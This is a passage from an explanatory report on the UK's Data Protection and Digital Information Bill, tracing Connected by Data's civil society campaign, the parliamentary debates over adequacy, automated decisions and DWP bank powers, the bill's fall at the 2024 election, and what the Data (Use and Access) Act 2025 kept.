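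Officials had also estimated that losing adequacy would cost £190 million to £460 million at the outset, mostly for new contracts, and then £210 million to £420 million a year in lost exports. Lord Vaux, a crossbench peer, found these figures "surprisingly low" compared with the New Economics Foundation's, according to Connected by Data's account of the debate. He was right about the compliance costs, but if the lost exports continued for ten years, the official total would be between £2.3 billion and £4.7 billion before discounting, well above the estimate Tennison used. This total includes lost export revenue, which is not the same as lost profit, so it cannot simply be subtracted from the bill's benefits. Officials left it out of their calculation of those benefits.

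All these costs would arise only if adequacy were lost, and nobody estimated how likely that was. If the chance was one in ten, the expected cost would be only £100 million to £160 million on the New Economics Foundation's figures.

Edwards thought the risk remote because the Commission asks whether a country's law is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Like Whittingdale, he cited New Zealand, and added that Israel and Canada had also kept adequacy without many features of the GDPR. Artz, Bellamy and Eduardo Ustaran, a data protection lawyer at Hogan Lovells, agreed with him. Bellamy also cited Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending data to the United States, as proof that the EU could be flexible, but the EU's highest court had struck it down in 2020. In its impact assessment, the government was more cautious than its witnesses and conceded that as the UK diverged from the GDPR, "the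 risk that the EU revokes its Adequacy decision increases".

techUK favoured flexibility because it thought a hairdresser should not need the same compliance system as a global corporation. It believed that the bill kept the GDPR's core principles and would not materially lower standards. Tennison pointed out that small firms already had exemptions, and argued that large companies might keep following the EU's rules anyway. Ross's evidence gives her some support, since he told MPs that most technology companies had adapted to the GDPR and that it was now "a common global standard".

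The European Commission (2025) has since renewed its adequacy decisions for the UK until 27 December 2031, after extending the old ones by six months to examine British law as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. eucrim's *Commission Renewed Adequacy Decisions for Data Transfers to the UK* reports that the Commission also took account of an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators.

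The Commission was judging a different law when it renewed adequacy, so the renewal does not prove Edwards right. RPC's *Data Use and Access Bill* (2024) notes that the new government had removed the earlier bill's changes to access requests and to organisations' accountability duties. The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn thinks the 2025 Act was less far-reaching than earlier proposals partly because of the need to keep adequacy. The Commission may have renewed adequacy because changes of this kind never seriously threatened it, or because Parliament had left out the changes that did.

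## How was the campaign run, and what became of the bill?

Connected by Data had three staff in September 2022, too few to cover such a long bill alone. It organised meetings where unions, charities, lawyers and academics could share their views, and used what they said in its briefings to Parliament.

### Meetings, a network and a newsletter

The first meeting was an online workshop on 30 September 2022. People from more than thirty organisations discussed eight subjects, from workers' rights to digital identity, and Connected by Data published an account of their concerns. Tennison had written her nineteen requests almost four weeks earlier, so the workshop did not set her agenda, but it brought out practical problems. Participants feared that organisations would escape the safeguards on automated decisions by giving a person a token role. They also doubted the government's economic case,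 noting that up to £153.3 million a year of the claimed benefit came from police officers no longer having to log why they had looked at personal data. Some saw a problem with their own side's ideas, since small organisations could not afford large public consultations.

Clement-Jones chaired the second meeting, in Parliament on 5 December. *Ensuring People Have a Say in Future Data Governance* (Freeguard, 2022) describes discussions of automated decisions, data at work and data in schools. Andrew Pakes of the union Prospect argued that employers would not consult workers about new technology unless the law required it. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics said that children had no choice about the data that school software collected, and that schools had few resources to find out what happened to it. She suggested that the software companies or the Department for Education,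 rather than schools, should carry out the impact assessments.

Tennison (2022) wrote in *Weeknotes* that the organisers had hoped to attract parliamentarians, but only Clement-Jones and Lord Lucas, a Conservative, came. Several people, including speakers, had dropped out, and the laptop the Lords provided did not work properly. She still thought the evening worthwhile because it gave her a reason to contact people. Clement-Jones proved a useful ally, as he later tabled amendments on decision subjects and on complaints by outside bodies.

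A week after the No. 2 bill appeared, Connected by Data held an open call on it. More than 30 people from civil society attended, according to Smith's *Open Call on DPDIB Mk2* (2023). They found the new text close to the old one and generally wanted ministers to amend it heavily, split it up or scrap it. The campaign wanted to give more people rights over automated decisions, but some attendees doubted that people made much use of the existing rights or could learn enough about a decision to challenge it.

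In June 2023 the organisation and the Trades Union Congress (TUC) brought three workers to the House of Commons to tell MPs how AI was affecting their jobs. Connected by Data's *Worker experience of the AI revolution* (2023) describes a packed committee room, with a better turnout than in December. Peacock, who had led for Labour in committee the month before, took the photograph of the event that appears in Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2023–24*.

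Connected by Data also set up the Data and AI Civil Society Network, which brought together more than 40 organisations that year. Members met regularly, shared a Signal group and had a public list of briefings on the bill. A workshop in February 2024 for charities new to the subject drew about 100 people, many of whom later joined the network. Besides digital rights groups, participants included the Church of England, the children's charity NSPCC and the consumer group Which?, according to Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2024–25*. These organisations could reach politicians and members of the public who were unlikely to read briefings on data protection law.

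Connected by Data's free newsletter, the *Data Policy Digest*, listed amendments, votes, briefings and press coverage, including the views of businesses that supported the bill. An April 2023 issue already included a joke about how long the bill was taking (*Data Policy Digest*, 2023). The seventeenth issue, in June 2024, reported that the bill had fallen.

### Amend the bill or drop it?

On 7 March 2023, the day before ministers introduced the second version of the bill, 26 groups wrote to Donelan urging her to "scrap this bill and begin again". The signatories included the Open Rights Group, Privacy International, Liberty, Big Brother Watch and the App Drivers & Couriers Union, but not Connected by Data (Rights and Security International, 2023).

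The letter had much in common with Tennison's briefings. The signatories objected to the changes to access requests, impact assessments and automated decisions, and to ministers' powers over the regulator. They also warned that ministers could approve data transfers to countries with weak protections. They wanted the government to return to the design stage and properly consult experts, civil society and the public. Open Rights Group's *26 civil society groups call on government to stop the Data Grab* called the bill a "power grab" and asked for a law that built on the GDPR.

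Connected by Data had good reasons to seek amendments instead. The government had a large majority and intended to pass something, and dropping the bill would have left the existing law in place, with no rights for decision subjects and no duty to consider effects on groups. At the December event, Tennison had said that no other current legislation offered a chance to change how automated decisions affected people.

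But amendments could also have made a bad bill easier to pass, by giving hesitant MPs and peers a concession to point to. A campaign to drop the bill avoided that risk and had a simpler message. It also suited groups that mainly wanted to protect existing rights. The Open Rights Group had been complaining about the process since before the bill existed. According to its evidence to MPs, in June 2022 it organised a letter from more than 30 organisations about the government's failure to engage with civil society.

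The two strategies were compatible in practice. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, signed the letter calling for the bill to be scrapped, but a year later published a joint letter asking Donelan to amend it. Public Law Project's *The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and the need for a statutory duty* (2024) asked her to write into law the government's standard for publishing details of the algorithms that public bodies use. Groups that favoured different strategies also worked together in the Network.

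### The late amendments

The bill returned to the Commons on 29 November 2023 for report stage, when all MPs can debate and amend a bill that a committee has examined. A few days earlier the government had tabled 240 amendments, covering more than 150 pages. Chris Bryant, who now led for Labour on the bill, said he had been told at a meeting on 16 November to expect only a few minor, technical ones. He proposed sending the bill back to committee and offered to complete the extra scrutiny within a fortnight. Whittingdale replied that the committee had already examined the bill in depth and that only "one or two" of the amendments introduced anything new. MPs rejected Bryant's motion by 275 votes to 209, according to Connected by Data's account of the debate.

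Political marketing and benefit fraud were two of the amendments' most contentious subjects. The government wanted the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to be able to obtain data from banks about benefit recipients' accounts, to look for signs of fraud or error. David Davis, a former Conservative minister, said he knew of no other case in which the state had sought to put people under surveillance without prior suspicion. Whittingdale would not rule out checks on people who received only a state pension, though he said they were not the "focus". The Commons approved the powers by 274 votes to 52, with only seven Labour MPs voting against.

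Labour did not support a Scottish National Party amendment to remove the new rules on automated decisions altogether, which lost by 279 votes to 37. Labour instead proposed extending the safeguards to partly automated decisions, but its amendment lost by 273 to 195. The government said the amendment was unnecessary because such decisions already had meaningful human involvement.

That reply answered the worry about token involvement, at least on paper. If an official approved whatever a computer recommended, the bill would have treated the decision as solely automated and the safeguards would have applied. But Labour's amendment would have helped people refused a benefit by an official who had really considered a computer's risk score, because these rules would have given them no right to know about the score.

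The bill passed its third reading, the final Commons vote, by 269 votes to 31. Labour said it supported the bill despite its objections, and abstained. The campaign's best remaining chance of changing the text was in the House of Lords, where the government had no majority.

### The Lords and the Horizon scandal

Peers debated the bill at second reading on 19 December, the last day before their Christmas break. In her briefing for the debate, Tennison complained that the government had added its 240 amendments "just before Commons Second reading", a mistake she repeated in her briefing for the Lords committee. The Commons second reading was in April, and the amendments came in November, before report stage. The correct date strengthens her complaint, because the Commons committee that should have examined the amendments had already finished its work.

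According to Connected by Data's summary, Clement-Jones observed that every speaker in the debate had expressed concerns. Lord Knight, for Labour, said that a new data protection bill was needed, "but perhaps not this one". Lord Bassam, also Labour, counted more than 40 places where ministers could make further rules by secondary legislation. Camrose answered that the ICO and industry groups supported the bill.

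Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative, raised the Post Office scandal. The Post Office had prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters, who ran its branches, for theft and false accounting, relying on shortfalls that its Horizon computer system had wrongly reported. Arbuthnot had campaigned for the victims for years. He wanted to change the legal presumption that computers work as intended, which had made it harder for defendants to challenge the evidence against them.

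After a television drama about the Horizon scandal caused a public outcry in January 2024, Connected by Data made the scandal the first point of its briefing for the Lords committee. According to its campaign page, the organisation said the bill would make similar scandals more likely and make it "even harder for campaigners to achieve justice".

The second claim was stronger. People accused because of a computer error need the records that might expose it, and the bill would have made it easier for organisations to refuse requests for those records. Under techUK's interpretation of "vexatious", the Post Office might have been able to refuse a request from a branch manager who was preparing to sue it.

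The first claim was weaker. Horizon's false accounts showed the danger of trusting computers, but people at the Post Office decided whom to prosecute, so the case was not a good example of the decisions that clause 14 would have permitted. Article 22 restricted decisions made by computers alone, so it would not have prevented those prosecutions, and replacing it would not have made them easier. The bill also did not alter the presumption that Arbuthnot wanted to change.

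### Data communities

The Lords began committee stage on 20 March in Grand Committee, where any peer can attend but no votes are held. A single objection blocks an amendment, so peers use this stage to question ministers and usually save their votes for report stage.

On the first day they discussed amendments on "data communities" from Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and campaigner for children's rights online. At second reading she had said that people should be able to assign their data rights to a third party for agreed purposes. This could help new businesses and communities as well as individuals. Drivers for a ride-hailing app, for example, might let an organisation request all their records together and look for patterns in their pay that would be much harder to see in one driver's records.

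The ODI welcomed the amendments, having spent years studying data trusts and other bodies that manage data on people's behalf. Data communities also suited Connected by Data's aim of giving people collective power over data. But they dealt with a different problem from Tennison's amendments on decision subjects. A data community would pool the rights its members already had as data subjects, so it could not help someone who had no such rights because the data was about other people.

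Peers spent seven days in committee and planned to hold report stage on 10 and 12 June, when they could have voted on decision subjects, collective complaints, data communities and the DWP's powers.

### How the bill fell

On 22 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called a general election for 4 July. Parliament dissolved on 30 May, before the bill had passed, and Privacy World's *What happened to the UK's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2024) explains that unfinished bills do not carry over to the next Parliament. In February the Commons had extended the bill's deadline to 12 December, according to Pinsent Masons (2024), but the dissolution ended the bill anyway.

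Parliament could still have passed the bill in the "wash-up", the last few days before a dissolution, when the government and opposition agree which unfinished bills to hurry through. Before the wash-up ended on 24 May, Parliament passed the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, which was closer to completion. The data bill still needed its Lords report stage and third reading, and the Commons would then have had to consider any changes made by the Lords.

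There seem to have been attempts to save the bill. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2024) quotes a Politico report that the government "wouldn't budge" on the DWP's powers, although it had apparently been considering concessions before the election was called. techUK's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill falls ahead of the UK* (2024) gives a similar explanation, that peers could not agree on what to do about the powers. techUK had supported the rest of the bill and was disappointed to lose it, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the damage done by the powers, which were added late.

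Lawyers gave more weight to the election. Mishcon de Reya's *The end of the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* says that before 22 May the bill had seemed destined to pass if time allowed, because Labour largely did not oppose it. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* (2024) attributes the bill's fall to unrelated politics, not its merits. These explanations are compatible with techUK's. Without an election, the government would have had months to negotiate or win the votes it needed, but with only two days left, a dispute over bank accounts was probably enough to stop the whole bill.

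Several less controversial measures fell with the bill, including digital identity services, the map of underground pipes and a new structure for the ICO. The ICO had already advertised for an interim chief executive to prepare for the change, but the advertisement disappeared.

### What Labour kept

Labour won the election and introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill that October. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, who had proposed amendments to the Conservative bill from the opposition benches, was the minister responsible for its replacement in the Lords. According to Computing's *UK Data Use and Access Bill reduces safeguards say peers*, the government expected the new bill to bring £10 billion of benefits over ten years, close to the £10.6 billion its predecessor had claimed for the old bill.

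The new bill became law on 19 June 2025. It left out some of the changes that Connected by Data had opposed and kept others:

| Subject | The bill that fell | The 2025 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Subject access requests | Refusal or a fee if "vexatious or excessive"; only a reasonable and proportionate search required | Existing "manifestly unfounded or excessive" test stays; same limit on searches |
| Impact assessments | Slimmer assessment, with no provision for seeking data subjects' views | Existing assessments stay, including the duty to seek views where appropriate |
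| Recognised legitimate interests | Statutory list, including democratic engagement, which ministers could extend | Similar list without democratic engagement, which ministers can extend |
| Automated decisions | Generally permitted with safeguards; tighter limits for special category data | Largely the same |

Most of the Act's data protection provisions, including those on recognised legitimate interests and automated decisions, came into force on 5 February 2026. The limit on searches took effect earlier, when the Act became law. Labour left the DWP's bank powers out of the bill that became the Act, but put a version of them in a separate fraud bill in January 2025.

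Connected by Data thought Labour's bill was an improvement, describing it in its 2024–25 annual report as "shorn of the most regressive aspects" of the old one but still in need of work. Members of the Network formed a group to campaign on the bill, mainly targeting its provisions on automated decision-making, which Labour had barely changed. The Open Rights Group said in a heading of its November 2024 briefing for peers that the bill "(still)" removes important protections for automated decision-making.

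In December Connected by Data signed a joint letter with the Open Rights Group, Big Brother Watch and the Public Law Project, all of which had wanted to scrap the earlier bill. Statewatch, another signatory, published the letter under the title *Decisions about people's lives made solely by machines must be banned*. That demand went further than Tennison's amendments of May 2023, in which she had accepted that computers could make most significant decisions and tried to give rights to more of the people affected.

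Clement-Jones made a similar case in the Lords. He said Labour's bill left individuals to enforce their rights when companies should have to show why automation was permissible, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. He repeated the Horizon argument, asking whether the government had learned nothing from the scandal. Kidron brought back her amendments on data communities, and a peer who supported them reminded Jones of what she had said on the subject in opposition that April. The Act did not include the amendments.
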